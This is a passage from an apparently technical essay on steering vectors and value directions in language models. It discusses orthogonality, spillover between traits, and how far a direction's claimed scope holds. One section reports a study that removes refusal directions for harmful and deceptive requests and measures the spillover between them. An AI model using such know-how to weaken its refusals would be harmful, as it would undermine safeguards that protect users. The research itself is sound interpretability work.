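Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added random directions perpendicular to each steering vector and measured the change in the trait using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. The average *d* was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

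However, the random directions did change the output. When they were as long as the steering vector, they moved Qwen's token scores 85–105% as far as steering did, and Llama's 54–84% as far. The trait scores stayed similar because a random direction contains little of any particular trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also point out that adding a random direction changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a replacement removes one vector as well as adding another. If both vectors move the scores equally far in unrelated directions, adding should change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacing. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, so they don't show that the added directions were unusually harmless.

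In their comparison of extraction methods for sentiment in Llama, a difference-in-means vector and a principal component pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the resulting texts differed by a *d* of only 0.19. The texts could be similar because neither vector changed sentiment much, so the comparison needs to include the unsteered model.

The experimental evidence is therefore weaker than the theoretical argument, but it's still true that successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. The extraction texts do determine the difference in means, and reading tests can distinguish vectors that have the same steering effect, because adding *n* to a vector changes the projections of any texts whose activations vary along *n*. Good steering results can show that a vector increases support for security under the tested conditions, but a researcher needs more evidence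 to call it the model's security direction.

### Vectors at right angles with linked effects

Two vectors with a cosine of zero don't necessarily affect behaviour independently. For example, if an output increases with the sum of two numbers in the activation vector, increasing either number raises that output, even though the two changes are at right angles.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a real example with vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but their effects on behaviour overlapped along one axis, how independently the model acted.

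*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compares several ways of separating the Big Five directions in two models, including forcing them to be at right angles. It concludes that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits how independently each can be controlled. Xenos and colleagues cite this work as evidence that putting directions at right angles doesn't alone guarantee independent behaviour.

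In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusal of five kinds of request, including harmful and deceptive ones. They represented each kind by two directions, removed those directions from the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing.

| Model | Overlap between kinds (0 to 1) | Effect on the same kind | Average effect on other kinds |
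|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 |

The spillover was nearly as large as the intended effect even where overlap was low. It could also be one-sided. In Gemma, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected refusal of harmful requests, but removing the directions for harmful requests had little effect on refusal of deceptive ones. Strong spillover occurred mainly where two kinds of request overlapped and the removed directions were also close to the directions for the decision to refuse.

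The low overlap scores are somewhat misleading, because Sharma and colleagues calculated them after taking out the components most closely related to the decision to refuse. The directions they removed in the experiment still included those components, so a shared tendency to refuse could account for much of the spillover. Value vectors may have a similar problem if they share a component that makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

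Comparing value directions in pairs can also miss a direction's overlap with several others combined. If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of nine mutually perpendicular directions, those nine together account for 81% of its squared length. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found this kind of dependence among directions that changed how models described themselves. The directions for attitudes to risk kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed one other family of directions, but only 7% when they removed all the other families together.

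A vector with some spillover can still be useful if its users know how large the side effect is. *PERSONA* (2026) measured this for two correlated traits and found that steering towards nervousness changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness. With the same measurement, users of a security vector would know how much conformity to expect.

### Values that need more than one dimension

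In 2024, Engels and colleagues argued that language models encode some features, such as hours, in at least two dimensions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that ConVA's success at steering shows that a single direction is enough for values. Successful steering doesn't show this, because changing activations along one direction can move a model towards a value even if the model encodes that value along several.

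The hours on a clock need two dimensions because they form a circle. Schwartz's ten values also form a circle, so representing all of them may take a plane or more. But the strength of support for one value, such as security, could still vary along a single line, so hours are not a close analogy for a single value.

A better reason to expect several dimensions is that a value can combine different things. The 19-value theory divides universalism into tolerance, concern for others and protection of nature. If two parts have directions of equal length at right angles, their average has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found trait directions that were useful for detection, but how well they steered depended strongly on context. The paper suggests that averaging over questionnaire items that differ from one another may explain these mixed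 results.

Later work partly supports using more than one dimension. Sharma and colleagues found that single directions had weaker effects and did not capture how kinds of refusal overlap, while using more than two dimensions caused more side effects.

Extra dimensions are also more likely to capture context, since the second-strongest pattern in a set of security texts could easily be their topic. A researcher can extract a direction for each part of the value and test whether the separate readings predict human ratings of new texts better than their average does. If they don't, one direction is enough for that purpose. If they do, the average can still serve as a summary, but users should know which parts it represents poorly.

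### Stating the scope

A short description can tell users what a direction covers. The entries below are invented for a security direction.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Safety and stability of oneself and one's relationships, including savings; excludes national security |
| Contrast | Support against opposition, not against neutral text |
| Contexts | Equal numbers of pairs about home, work, money and neighbours |
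| Language and source | English stories written by another model; tested on natural advice |
| Model and activations | One named model, layer 15, averaged over the response |
| Supported use | Ranking advice by support for security; steering not tested |
| Related values | Scores also rise with conformity, by 20% as much |
| Known gaps | Political texts, other languages and texts in which security conflicts with independence |
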